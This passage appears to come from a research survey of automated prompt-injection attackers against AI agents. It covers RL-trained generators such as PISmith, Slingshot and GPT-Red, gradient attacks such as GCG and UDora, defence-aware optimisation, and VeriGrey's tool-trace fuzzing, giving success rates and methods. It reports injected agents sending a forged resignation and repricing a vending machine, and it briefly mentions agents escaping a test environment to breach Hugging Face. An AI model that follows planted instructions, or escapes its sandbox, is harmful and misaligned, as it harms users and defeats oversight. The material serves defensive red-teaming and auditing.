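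*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems that arise when successful injections are rare. The attacker may copy its first lucky injections and stop trying anything else. If it keeps exploring, the many failures can outweigh the few successes in each update. PISmith adds a bonus for varied text when variety drops too low, and increases the bonus when successes are scarce. It also multiplies the advantage of successful injections by a factor that shrinks to 1 as successes become common.

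Both changes raised the success rate. Against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a small model trained to resist injections, plain GRPO succeeded in 5% of attempts, averaged over 13 benchmarks, and PISmith succeeded in 87%. PISmith's rate fell to 9% without the variety bonus and to 57% without the extra weight on successes.

The attacker had trained on only 100 examples from one of the 13 benchmarks, so most of this success was on tasks it had never seen. TAP and PAIR averaged 11% and 16%. But the 13 benchmarks involve answering questions or summarising documents, with no tools to call. On AgentDojo, where the target has to choose the right tool and fill in the right inputs, PISmith succeeded in 24% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, compared with 95% on InjecAgent.

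Yin and colleagues then added software tasks from another agent benchmark to the training set, and the attacker's success rate on AgentDojo rose from 24% to 52%. The target was the same in both tests, so gaps in the attacker's training explained much of the target's apparent resistance in the first test.

AutoInject, by Chen and colleagues, changes the reward to score candidates by comparison, so the attacker can learn from a group in which none has succeeded yet. The method reached a 21.88% success rate against Meta-SecAlign-70B, on which template attacks failed completely.

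A trained attacker won't necessarily beat a good search. Ma and colleagues trained RL-Hammer and PISmith on the schedules published for each method, then ran them in AgentDojo against GPT-4o-mini with various defences. Both did better than they had with less training, and PISmith improved by a wide margin. AutoDojo's search was still the strongest attack against eight of the defences, but AutoDojo is Ma and colleagues' own method, so they had more reason to tune it well.

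### Slingshot

Nellessen and Kachman (2026), in *David vs. Goliath*, used reinforcement learning to train Slingshot, a language model that attacks an agent by talking to it, without planting anything in the agent's data. Slingshot has no tools of its own and tries to get the agent to use tools in ways the agent would normally refuse. It sees the agent's replies and shortened tool outputs. Slingshot's main reward depends on whether the agent made the forbidden tool calls, which the environment checks. A judge model adds a smaller reward for a coherent strategy. The reward shrinks if the agent refuses or ends the conversation.

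On 41 held-out tasks, with 100 attempts at each, Slingshot succeeded 67.0% of the time against an agent running Qwen2.5-32B. Before training, the same attacker model, with a prompt full of strategic advice, succeeded 1.7% of the time. On the tasks that each could solve, Slingshot needed an average of 1.3 attempts to succeed once, and the untrained model needed 52.3.

Nellessen and Kachman picked these tasks because the untrained attacker nearly always failed on them, so the baseline was bound to be low. They also built their 575 tasks by changing names and wording in a smaller set, so some held-out tasks may closely resemble training tasks. Neither point comes close to explaining a rise to 67.0%, but both make it harder to tell how well Slingshot would do on unfamiliar tasks.

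Slingshot drifted towards short messages of about 70 tokens that read like instructions to a machine, although the researchers had expected it to learn elaborate social engineering. Letting it talk for up to three turns made little difference. Its success rate during training peaked at 77.4%, compared with 73.1% when it sent a single message.

### How well experience transfers to a new target

Slingshot's short messages also worked on some models that it had not trained against, succeeding in 57.8% of attempts against DeepSeek V3.1 and 56.0% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. The untrained attacker with a plain prompt already succeeded 40.7% of the time against Gemini, so training added less there than the 56.0% suggests. Against GPT-5 Nano, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 3 Haiku, Slingshot succeeded in 1% of attempts or fewer, and the untrained attacker with the strategic prompt did slightly better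 on all three. GPT-5 Nano refused Slingshot 99.0% of the time and the untrained attacker 61.6% of the time. Training had apparently taught Slingshot a style that made some models more likely to refuse.

RL-Hammer's results are similarly uneven. Each row of the table shows an attacker trained against the named model, with Llama-3.1-8B as the easy target. Each cell gives that attacker's success rate on InjecAgent.

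| Trained against | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7% | 1% | 56% | 0% | 38% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92% | 0% | 4% | 7% | 2% |
| GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 | 29% | 72% | 18% | 6% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% | 0% | 92% | 10% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 0% | 8% | 83% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2% | 0% | 24% | 8% | 77% |

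Every attacker does well against a model it trained on, though Wen and colleagues slightly overstate this in their text, which gives a success rate of at least 80% for every target. Success against other models is hard to predict. The attacker trained on GPT-5-mini never succeeded against GPT-5, a larger model from the same family. Adding GPT-5 to the training raised the success rate against GPT-5 to 72% but lowered the rate against GPT-5-mini from 92% to 29%.

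One reason may be that the attackers often settle on a narrow method. Wen and colleagues describe one that wrapped every goal in the same opening and closing sentences, and they note that a user could reuse those sentences without the attacker model. But a fixed template like that depends on a weakness that another model may not have. So if an attacker trained on an older model fails against a newer one, the newer model may be robust, or it may have different weaknesses.

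### OpenAI's attacker for the Atlas browser

OpenAI has worked on trained attackers since at least 2024, when Beutel, Xiao and colleagues looked for ways to make the attacks varied as well as successful (*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*). In December 2025 the company described an attacker that targets the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, a browser whose agent can read pages, click and type for the user.

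According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), this attacker combines training with search. While reasoning about an attack, it can send a candidate injection to a simulator, which runs the browser agent as if the agent had come across that text. The simulator returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection, and can repeat the process several times before committing to a final version. Reinforcement learning then rewards the attacker for the result.

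Outside attackers can't do quite the same thing, because OpenAI hides the agent's full reasoning from users. The company expects this advantage to help its own attacker find weaknesses before outsiders do.

In OpenAI's published example, the user asks for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email leads the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. The company says the attacker can get the agent to carry out harmful sequences of tens or hundreds of steps, and the attacker reportedly found strategies that had not appeared in human testing or outside reports. OpenAI trained a new version of the browser agent on the attacks and released it to all Atlas users. OpenAI gave no attack success rates for the agent before or after this training, so readers can't tell how much safer the new version was.

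### GPT-Red

In July 2026 OpenAI announced a much larger attacker, GPT-Red. The accompanying paper, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), describes self-play training, in which the attacker and several defender models improve together.

Each round starts with an ordinary task for one of the defenders, a place where outside text could enter, and a harmful goal. The attacker may change only the text in that place, for example one search result or a file the user didn't write. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original content. Before submitting a final injection, it can query the defender. After a query, it sometimes sees the defender's full run and often sees how likely the defender was to produce each token. Programs and judge models then check that a real attacker could have placed the final injection there, and the attacker earns nothing for an invalid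 one. The defender then continues its task with the injection in place. The attacker earns a reward if the defender carries out the harmful goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task.

As the defenders learn to resist one kind of attack, the attacker's success rate dips until the attacker finds another. In a smaller experiment, later versions of the attacker were better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender. Attackers trained against a defender that didn't change did well mainly against that defender. Wallace and colleagues also found that an attacker facing only one defender tended towards mode collapse, so they used several defenders.

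They also ran a comparison that was missing from *The Attacker Moves Second*. They gave an untrained attacker a fixed number of queries to use either for independent attempts or for a series in which it could read each result before writing the next attempt. The series succeeded more often, and its lead grew with the number of queries. This is good evidence that feedback helps beyond allowing more tries, although the test used direct injections in chats instead of text planted in an agent's data.

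OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports the result that drew most attention. In a copy of IPI Arena that OpenAI built, with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios, so the result shows that its skill carries over to new tasks.

It is less clear what the 13% measures, but it is probably the average success rate of human-written attacks, because the paper describes the same comparison in terms of average attack success rate. It would be surprising if the whole crowd had broken only 13% of scenarios on GPT-5.1, since people in the original contest broke 35% even on Claude Opus 4.5, where very few attempts worked.

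Training also doesn't account for the whole 71-point gap between GPT-Red and the human testers. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.5, the model they built GPT-Red from, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack without querying the target. It did much better with queries, and GPT-Red did better still. The effect of RL is therefore only the difference between GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 with queries. The paper also warns that people may find kinds of attack, or whole scenarios, that GPT-Red would not consider.

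In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each attacked a coding agent on ten held-out tasks that involved stealing data. GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easy tasks but then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red also succeeded on harder ones.

The most realistic test targeted an agent, built by the company Andon Labs, that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulation. It then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth over $100 and offered it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses and says it is testing new safeguards. Attacks developed in simulation can evidently work on a live system, at least when the simulation is a close copy, which few outside attackers would have.

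GPT-Red's attacks also worked on OpenAI models that it hadn't trained against, and succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the older ones. But the published targets are all OpenAI models, except possibly the vending machine agent, whose underlying model OpenAI doesn't name. RL-Hammer's attackers transferred poorly between developers' models, so GPT-Red might do much worse against a model from Anthropic or Google.

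GPT-Red has kept finding new problems since the announcement. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI disclosed injections that agents copied into their own emails and files, much as a computer worm spreads. The injections spread this way only in simulated environments, and OpenAI plans to train future models against them.

### What the defender gained

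OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to make its own models harder to attack. After GPT-Red finished training, OpenAI used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6. The results differ greatly from test to test.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.05% of attempts succeeded |
| GPT-Red in the copy of IPI Arena | under 4% succeeded |
| Human attacks from IPI Arena, replayed | no real successes |
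| Strong GPT-Red attacks, datasets and a domain left out of training | GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89%, depending on the set |

The 0.05% success rate, about one attempt in 2,000, applies only to direct injections. The bookkeeper's agent faces indirect injections, so the other rows are a better guide.

The last row shows the hardest test. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for evaluation. They also excluded one dataset from each area of work and all agentic coding tasks from training. The model's resistance to these attacks improved during training, so it had learned something more general than a list of known injections. It still failed in up to nearly half the cases, though some of those failures may be grading errors.

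In both tests that used GPT-Red as a live attacker, GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, but GPT-Red had not trained against GPT-5.6 and could only revise its injections within each attempt. An attacker trained against GPT-5.6 might do considerably better, as RL-Hammer did against GPT-4o once GPT-4o became a training target. The replayed human attacks are an even easier test because nobody revised them for GPT-5.6. A low failure rate on these tests is good evidence of progress against GPT-Red but weaker evidence about attackers who work differently.

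OpenAI has not released GPT-Red's weights, code or training environments. It says that keeping the model internal stops attackers from using its malicious abilities, which is a reasonable concern, but this also means that nobody outside the company can repeat the 84% result or try GPT-Red on another developer's agent. The paper doesn't give the number of environments or the amount of computing power, except to say that the training run was about as large as the RL stage for recent GPT-5 models. OpenAI says that the extra training left GPT-5.6's normal abilities intact and didn't make it refuse more legitimate requests, but neither the paper nor the announcement gives figures for this. According to the paper, OpenAI began to train its production models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors with GPT-5.2, but the announcement says GPT-5.3.

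## What can "white-box" mean when the target is an agent?

OpenAI's attackers had access that most real attackers lack. The attacker for Atlas read the browser agent's full reasoning, and GPT-Red often saw how likely the defender was to produce each token. Testers call such access grey-box or white-box, but these terms don't specify which parts of the agent the tester can access. An agent consists of a model, the software that runs its loop, a set of tools and often a defence, and a tester can have full access to one of these and none to the others.

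### What a tester may see

The table compares three parties who might test or attack the bookkeeper's agent. The outsider can email the bookkeeper but has no other connection with the firm. The developer is the company that built the agent, and the auditor is an independent tester the developer has invited. The entries describe what each would normally have, though contracts and products vary.

| What there is to see | Outsider | Auditor | Developer |
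|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights and gradients | Only for open models | Rarely | Only if it trained the model or uses an open one |
| Private reasoning | No | Sometimes, by agreement | Yes if it trained the model, otherwise often only a summary |
| The defence's rules | Only if someone has published them | By agreement | Yes, except for a defence it bought |
| The user's task | Has to guess | Yes, in its own tests | Yes in tests, and in live use if it keeps logs |
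| Tool schemas | Often, for public tools | Usually | Yes |
| Tool source code | Only for open-source tools | By agreement | Yes for its own tools, not always for others |
| Tool traces | No, only visible effects such as a payment arriving | Usually for its own tests, by agreement for live use | Yes, if it records them |

The developer's column has so many conditions because the company that builds an agent often rents the model from a second company and gets some of the tools from a third. A small firm that sells a mailbox agent may know every line of its email tool's code but have no access to the model's weights. The outsider's column can also change, because someone who buys the same mailbox agent can practise attacks on their own account, where they choose the user's task and may be able to watch the tool calls.

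### Definitions built around the model

In a white-box software test, the tester can read the source code. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapts the term to AI, using it for access to a model's weights, activations (the numbers it computes internally) and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune it. The paper puts source code, documentation and deployment details in a separate category, outside-the-box access. A tester can therefore have complete white-box access in this sense without seeing any of the code.

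Nasr and colleagues also define white-box access as complete knowledge of the target model, and their definition doesn't mention tools. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access to a model from information about it, and counts tools as information. At the lowest of its three levels of disclosure, an outside evaluator learns which tools the model has. The middle level adds non-public tool configurations, and the highest adds the design of the software that runs the agent. No level includes the tools' source code. The omission is understandable in a paper about dangerous capabilities, but it would be serious in a test of the bookkeeper's agent, because the model's weights can't show whether the tool that saves attachments checks their file names.

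Papers on attacks use the labels in still other ways. Hofer and colleagues call an attacker black-box if it can only query the model, but they assume it knows the agent's tool schemas and prompt templates. Participants in IPI Arena could also only query the model, but they did not know the full schemas. *SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a defence, calls an attack white-box because the attacker knows the defence's scoring rules, although the attack doesn't use the model's weights. Comparing "white-box" results across these papers would therefore mean comparing attackers with very different information.

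### Reading a tool and controlling one

A tester can learn how a tool behaves by reading its schema or code. Controlling the tool is a different threat, because the attacker then decides how it behaves. Someone who emails the bookkeeper controls one message that the mailbox tool returns, but the tool still works as its programmer intended. In the *VeriGrey* example of a malicious security scanner, the attacker ran the tool and could choose every output.

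An attacker who publishes a tool also writes its schema. The schema enters the model's context before the user's request does, so the attacker's text can reach the model even if the agent never calls the tool. Hofer and colleagues mention ToolHijacker, an automated method meant to make agents choose a malicious tool over a benign one.

The remedies also differ, because a developer can fix a bug in a legitimate tool, but the owner of a malicious tool can change it again at any time. The developer therefore has to decide which owners to trust and watch their tools for changes. Tests should report results for the two kinds of access separately. If one attack generator can only read the tool descriptions and another can edit them, the second may succeed more often because it has more power over the agent, not because it has better information.

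### What access to the model has added

The best-known attack that uses a model's weights is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which researchers developed in 2023 for jailbreaks. It adds a string of tokens to the attacker's instruction and adjusts the string to make a chosen response more likely. The quantity it tries to reduce is

L = −log P(target response | prompt containing the string)

At each step, GCG uses the gradient of L to estimate which tokens to replace, tries a batch of replacements and keeps the best. The resulting strings usually look like gibberish.

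*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) is an early demonstration of white-box attacks on agents. The tests used 100 cases from InjecAgent and two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, and assumed that the attacker had full access to the agent's model, defences and prompts. The eight defences included detectors, warnings in the prompt, paraphrasing of outside text and further training of the model. With GCG and related methods, the attack success rate exceeded 50% against every defence tested on each model.

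These results are now mainly of historical interest. Both models are old and weak, and the success check covered only the agent's next one or two outputs. The optimisation also targeted only the agent's first step. When an attack needed one call to collect private data and another to send it away, the strings helped much less with the second call.

Choosing a target response is also difficult. GCG requires a fixed target text, such as an opening sentence that agrees to the attacker's request, but agents usually reason before they act, and different models reason in different styles. *UDora* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2025) takes the target from the agent's own reasoning. It records the reasoning, finds places where the name of the attacker's chosen tool would fit, and optimises the string to make the name more likely there. Then it records the agent's new reasoning and repeats the process.

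On 100 InjecAgent cases in which a plain injected instruction had failed, UDora succeeded in 99% against Llama-3.1-8B and GCG in 77%. The 99% includes every case in which at least one of eight UDora settings worked. Individual settings succeeded in 75% to 92% of cases, so some did no better than GCG. UDora's advantage was clearer in a simulated online shop, where the better of its two modes had a success rate of 56.75%, compared with 15% for GCG.

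UDora can work without the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues also attacked an email agent running GPT-4o, using only the token probabilities that the model's interface returned. They note that the method still needs these probabilities, which some services don't provide.

Hofer and colleagues made the most direct comparison between gradients and ordinary queries by adapting GCG and TAP to AgentDojo. They used 80 pairs of user task and injection task and three target models: Qwen3-4B, Gemma3-4B and GPT-5. Only Qwen3-4B allows a direct comparison, because they couldn't run TAP on Gemma for technical reasons and GPT-5's weights are not public.

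| Attack on Qwen3-4B | Needs the weights? | ASR | Average time per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, one user task | Yes | 23.0% | 1.5 hours |
| GCG, many user tasks | Yes | 24.1% | 21.9 hours |
| TAP, one user task | No | 44.6% | 0.6 hours |
| TAP, many user tasks | No | 45.2% | 2.4 hours |

TAP did about twice as well as GCG in less time, partly because it used GPT-5 as its attacker model, while GCG had no language model to propose wording. With the weaker GPT-5-mini, TAP still beat GCG when it attacked one user task at a time, but its many-task version did much worse than GCG. A capable attacker model can evidently help an attack more than gradients do, at least against a small target.

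The gradients themselves seem to have contributed very little. In a test on two of AgentDojo's four workplaces, Hofer and colleagues replaced the gradient's suggestions with random ones and left the rest of GCG unchanged. The random version had an ASR of about 33%, compared with 25% for the original. Both versions used the model's token probabilities to choose among candidates, so the test doesn't show that access to the model is useless. It also doesn't show what a company could do with the gradients of its own frontier model. GCG's results on GPT-5 come from strings optimised on open models, and fewer than 1% of those attempts succeeded.

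### What knowledge of the defence has added

An attacker can know how a defence works without having the model's weights, and the benefit of each needs its own measurement. One experiment by Zhan and colleagues comes close to this. They kept full access to the model fixed and compared strings optimised for the undefended agent with strings optimised for the agent and its defence together. To get past a detector, for example, they minimised a weighted sum

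αL_attack + (1 − α)L_detect

where L_detect falls as the detector becomes more likely to classify the text as harmless. The table gives the ASR for two defences that were designed to stop gibberish strings.

| Defence | Agent's model | String ignores the defence | String accounts for the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for unlikely text | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Filter for unlikely text | Llama3-8B | 22% | 61% |
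| Paraphrasing | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing | Llama3-8B | 8% | 54% |

Knowing the defence made a large difference in all four cases. This attacker could also optimise directly against the filter or the paraphrasing model, which someone who had only read a description of the defence could not do.

The SIEVE study tested a much weaker form of informed attack. SIEVE plans the expected tool calls before the agent reads any outside content. Ordinary code approves calls that match the plan, and a language model helps score the others, mainly on whether the user's task needs them. SIEVE blocks calls with low scores. Liang and colleagues tested it on AgentLure, a benchmark whose injections are disguised as information relevant to the task.

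In the informed attack, a language model rewrote each injection once. It had access to the user's task, SIEVE's scoring policy and threshold, and SIEVE's judgment of the original injection. It could change the wording but not the harmful action or where the text appeared. ASR rose from 5.94% to 7.5% (from 19 to 24 successes in 320 cases), a difference that chance could explain. The test also did not include a rewriter without the scoring policy, so even a larger rise would not have shown how much access to the policy contributed.

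A single rewrite is a weak test mainly because the attacker never learns whether it worked, and so can't use a failure to write a better one, as an iterative-adaptive attacker would. One try also misses attacks that work only occasionally. If each rewrite of an injection had an independent 5% chance of success, 20 rewrites would produce at least one success about 64% of the time.

A better model for such a test is the long search that Nasr and colleagues ran against MELON, with and without information about the defence. SIEVE might hold up well under a search like this, but we can't tell from the single rewrite.

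In all 19 attacks that beat SIEVE before any rewriting, the user had told the agent to follow instructions in an outside source, such as an email or a calendar event, and the attacker had completely replaced those instructions. SIEVE had no trusted copy of the original instructions to compare with. These attackers succeeded because they controlled the source, and they did not need to know anything about the defence.

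### Should a test assume an informed attacker?

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key should need to be secret, because an army can change a key far more easily than a whole system. Nasr and colleagues cite this idea, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, when they argue that a test should use the strongest attacker available, one who knows the defence's design and has plenty of computing power. They also recommend that companies give human testers the details of any defences.

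The principle suits agents for practical reasons. Many defences are public because their inventors publish papers and code. Employees who know how a defence works may leave, and attackers can buy the product and experiment with it. Most defences for agents also have nothing like a cryptographic key, which can be replaced if it leaks. MELON, for example, relies partly on attackers not knowing about the harmless request it gives the agent in the second run. Once they learn how this works, the developer may have to redesign the defence. A developer who tests only against uninformed attackers is assuming that real attackers won't learn how the defence works.

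Testing with an informed attacker can make an agent look much easier to attack than it is for outsiders. Few people who might email the bookkeeper can compute gradients through the firm's agent and its detector, as Zhan and colleagues did. An outsider could optimise a string on an open model and try it on the firm's agent, but Hofer and colleagues found that such transfer usually fails. Strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B had an ASR of about 22% to 36% on larger Qwen models, but below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The best result on another company's model was 7.7%, on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They conclude that query-only access is still a meaningful barrier for attackers.

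That barrier applies to the weights, but not to everything an informed attacker might know. Outsiders can often learn a public tool's schema or read about a published defence, and TAP broke 14% to 30% of the scenarios on GPT-5 using only queries. Testing with an informed attacker is the right way to find out whether a defence can fail. To estimate how often outsiders will succeed, a tester also needs a result for an attacker who has only what outsiders can get. It is better to report both results, as Nasr and colleagues did for MELON.

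### What access auditors need

Auditors often get less access than the debate about white-box access might suggest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and products. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could examine only seven questions agreed in advance, and they couldn't query the main model involved.

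Casper and colleagues argue for giving auditors more access. An auditor who can only query a system can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and can't study a component, such as a filter, separately from the rest. Code and documentation would help the auditor choose better tests. Companies worry about theft, so the paper suggests letting auditors run any analysis on a model without being able to copy its weights.

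*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum, arguing that it carries fewer risks for the company, works for any kind of model, and shows how the system behaves. This last advantage matters for agents because only running the whole system can show whether a planted email leads to a harmful action. But an auditor still needs more access to find out why the action happened or what other inputs might cause it.

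For agents, the most useful argument may be Brundage and colleagues' warning against treating an evaluation of one component as if it established the risk of the whole system. An audit of the bookkeeper's agent would make this mistake if it examined the model in depth but ignored the tools. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep access to non-public information, in proportion to the audit's scope and the confidence people will place in it.

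Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much access helps an auditor by training small neural networks as auditors and varying how much of the target model they could see, how many queries they could make, and how large they were. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access in estimating whether a classifier treated two groups differently. Access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped the model's real answers for others. For detecting lies by language models, most of the benefit came from the first step into the model's internal layers, and going deeper sometimes made the auditor worse at recognising new kinds of lies. An auditor could sometimes make up for limited access with more data or computing power. None of the three tasks involved an agent's tools, though Goyal and colleagues say researchers could extend the method to documentation and logs.

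Giving an automated auditor more information doesn't always make it better. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) found this in *Audit tools of the trade* using Petri, a system in which one language model invents situations to see whether another will misbehave. They gave the auditor model either a codebase to draw on or records of the target's earlier behaviour on a related benchmark. Neither had a consistent effect on how often the target followed harmful instructions or gave in to a user's bad idea. The records raised the scores for cheating on impossible coding tasks, but a summary of the benchmark alone produced most of that increase. The codebase lowered the cheating scores in some pairings of auditor and target. But it came from an unrelated open-source project, so the experiment doesn't show how an auditor would do with the code of the target's own tools.

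## Does recording the agent's tool calls help the search?

Tool traces are often the easiest inside information for a developer to collect, because the software that runs the agent already handles every tool call. SIRAJ and the agent version of TAP show these calls to the attacker model. VeriGrey, an attack generator that Zhang and colleagues published in March 2026, also uses them to select which failed injections get more attempts. The idea comes from coverage-guided fuzzing, a method of testing ordinary software.

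### Coverage-guided fuzzing

A fuzzer runs a program on many slightly altered inputs and records which ones make it crash. A coverage-guided fuzzer also keeps any input that makes the program do something new, and it makes its next inputs by altering the ones it has kept. This gives it something to guide its search before the first crash. An attack generator that is told only whether each attack succeeded gets little information to guide its search while every attack fails.

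*Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* (Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury, 2017) illustrates the benefit with a program that reads images. The program rejects invalid images early, so the fuzzer needs valid ones to test the rest of the code. Suppose that altering a valid image gives another valid image 10% of the time, while altering an invalid one gives a valid image only 0.001% of the time. The fuzzer should then keep any valid image it finds, even if the program handles that image perfectly, because it is 10,000 times more likely than an invalid one to lead to another valid image.

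The fuzzer American Fuzzy Lop (AFL) popularised the method after its release in 2013. It adds a few instructions at each branch, a point where the program can continue in more than one way. These instructions record every transition from one block of code to the next. AFL keeps an input if the run contains a new transition or repeats a known one a markedly different number of times. *Technical Details*, from the documentation of AFL's successor, AFL++, describes a test on a program that applies changes to files. Altering inputs blindly reached 265 different transitions, while AFL reached 2,597.

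A fuzzer also has to decide how many new inputs to make from each one it keeps, a number called the input's energy. Böhme and colleagues gave more energy to inputs that took rare paths through the code, and in 24 hours their version of AFL exposed three vulnerabilities that the original missed.

### From branches to tool calls

VeriGrey records the sequence of tool calls because code branches are a poor measure of what an agent does. The software that runs the agent's loop executes much the same code whether the agent reads a file or overwrites one, since that choice is made inside the model. A harmless run and a harmful run could therefore look nearly identical to a fuzzer that recorded only branches.

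To record tool calls, the tester adds a small wrapper where the agent's software calls tools. The wrapper logs the tool's name and inputs, then runs the tool as usual. The tester must be able to modify the agent's software, but doesn't need to know how the tools work inside.

VeriGrey keeps a failed injection if it leads to a sequence of calls that the campaign has not produced before. It then adds one point of energy if the run used a new tool, one if it made a new transition between two tools, and one for the new sequence. Each point gives the injection one more rewrite. Suppose the bookkeeper's agent has so far searched the mailbox, opened a message, saved its attachment, opened another message and saved that attachment. The table shows how VeriGrey would treat four later runs. For simplicity, the example ignores the inputs to each call.

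| Calls in the later run | What is new | Rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| search, open, save, open, save | Nothing | Not kept |
| search, open, save | The sequence | 1 |
| search, open, search, open | The transition from open to search, and the sequence | 2 |
| search, open, send | The send tool, the transition to it, and the sequence | 3 |

In the last run, the agent may only have emailed the bookkeeper to ask whether the request was genuine. The attack failed, but the injection got the agent to use the tool that the attacker needs, and VeriGrey can act on this without asking a judge model to score the attempt. The second run is less promising, since the agent just stopped after one invoice. AFL is stricter about new sequences. It discards an input if every transition in the run is familiar and occurs about as often as in earlier runs, even if the sequence is new. This keeps AFL from collecting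 variations on the same behaviour.

VeriGrey's looser rule could cause trouble because agents vary from run to run. An injection that the agent ignored might look new only because the agent did the user's task in a different order. A slightly different search keyword in the recorded inputs might also make a sequence count as new. AFL runs each new input several times to check that it takes the same path, but VeriGrey's algorithm has no such step. Repeating runs takes AFL little time because it often tries 80,000 inputs in about a minute. VeriGrey had at most 100 agent runs in each of its main tests, and repeats would use up many of them.

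VeriGrey also uses the trace to diagnose failed injections. It shows the attacker model the failed injection and the resulting tool calls, and the attacker model works out whether the agent ignored the injection or tried to follow it and got stuck. An injection that the agent ignored needs to be more persuasive, and one that it tried to follow needs clearer instructions.

### Results on AgentDojo

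Zhang and colleagues ran a separate campaign for each of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. The generator tried to achieve every injection task in the user task's workplace, 8.7 on average. The campaign ended when the generator had achieved them all or had used 100 agent runs, about 11 per injection task. They compared VeriGrey with a black-box generator on three models, for a total of 582 campaigns. The table gives the share of injection tasks that each generator achieved at least once.

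| Model | Black-box generator | VeriGrey | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% | 10.6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 67.6% | 81.7% | 14.1 |

VeriGrey did better on all three models, and nearly twice as well on GPT-4.1. The gain on Qwen3 might have been larger with harder scenarios, because both generators achieved every injection task in the Slack workspace.

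It's hard to say why the gain varied so much. The same model wrote the attacks and ran the agent under test, so changing the model changed both the attacker and the agent. Gemini 2.5 Flash may have been harder to mislead than GPT-4.1, or it may have been worse at writing injections. A test with one attacker model against all three agents would have distinguished between these explanations.

### How much of the gain comes from the tool traces?

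The two generators differ in more than their access to tool traces. VeriGrey also tells its attacker model to present the injection task as a necessary part of the user's task, which Zhang and colleagues call context bridging. Context bridging requires a guess at what the user asked for, but no tool trace. Zhang and colleagues removed each component in turn and repeated all 97 campaigns with GPT-4.1. AgentDojo rates an injection task's difficulty by how many steps it takes and how sensitive the action is.

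| Version | Easy tasks | Medium tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full VeriGrey | 88.1% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 70.7% |
| Without tool feedback | 79.1% | 20.2% | 21.6% | 59.6% |
| Without context bridging | 60.2% | 10.1% | 13.4% | 44.0% |
| Black-box generator | 55.2% | 7.6% | 11.3% | 37.7% |

Removing the tool feedback reduced VeriGrey's 33-point gain by 11.1 percentage points, or a third. Removing context bridging, which shapes how VeriGrey words its injections, reduced the gain by more than twice as much. The paper reports that loss as 25.8 points, though the two percentages it gives differ by 26.7. Most of VeriGrey's advantage on GPT-4.1 therefore came from the wording, which a tester could copy without recording any tool calls.

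The feedback helped even less without context bridging. The version with only the feedback beat the black-box generator by 6.3 points, although small differences in the instructions to the attacker model could account for some of this gap. On hard tasks, the gap was only 2.1 points. With context bridging, the feedback doubled the success rate on hard tasks, from 21.6% to 43.3%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the feedback helps most on hard tasks because it favours injections that lead to long, complex sequences of calls. That doesn't explain why the feedback helped so little without context bridging. A likely reason is that when an agent ignores an injection, it makes only the calls the user's task requires, so its trace contains little that could improve the next attempt. Once the injections are persuasive enough for the agent to start on the attacker's task, the trace shows how far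 the agent got.

Even the 11.1 points may not all be due to the information in the traces. The version of VeriGrey without tool feedback kept every injection and rewrote each one once, so it couldn't concentrate on promising candidates, which a generator can do without traces. *AgentVigil* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) scores its candidates by how often they succeed and whether they break scenarios that earlier ones did not. The drop might have been smaller if the version without tool feedback had used a similar rule. The ablation also removed both uses of the traces, choosing candidates and diagnosing failures, at the same time, so it can't show which contributed more.

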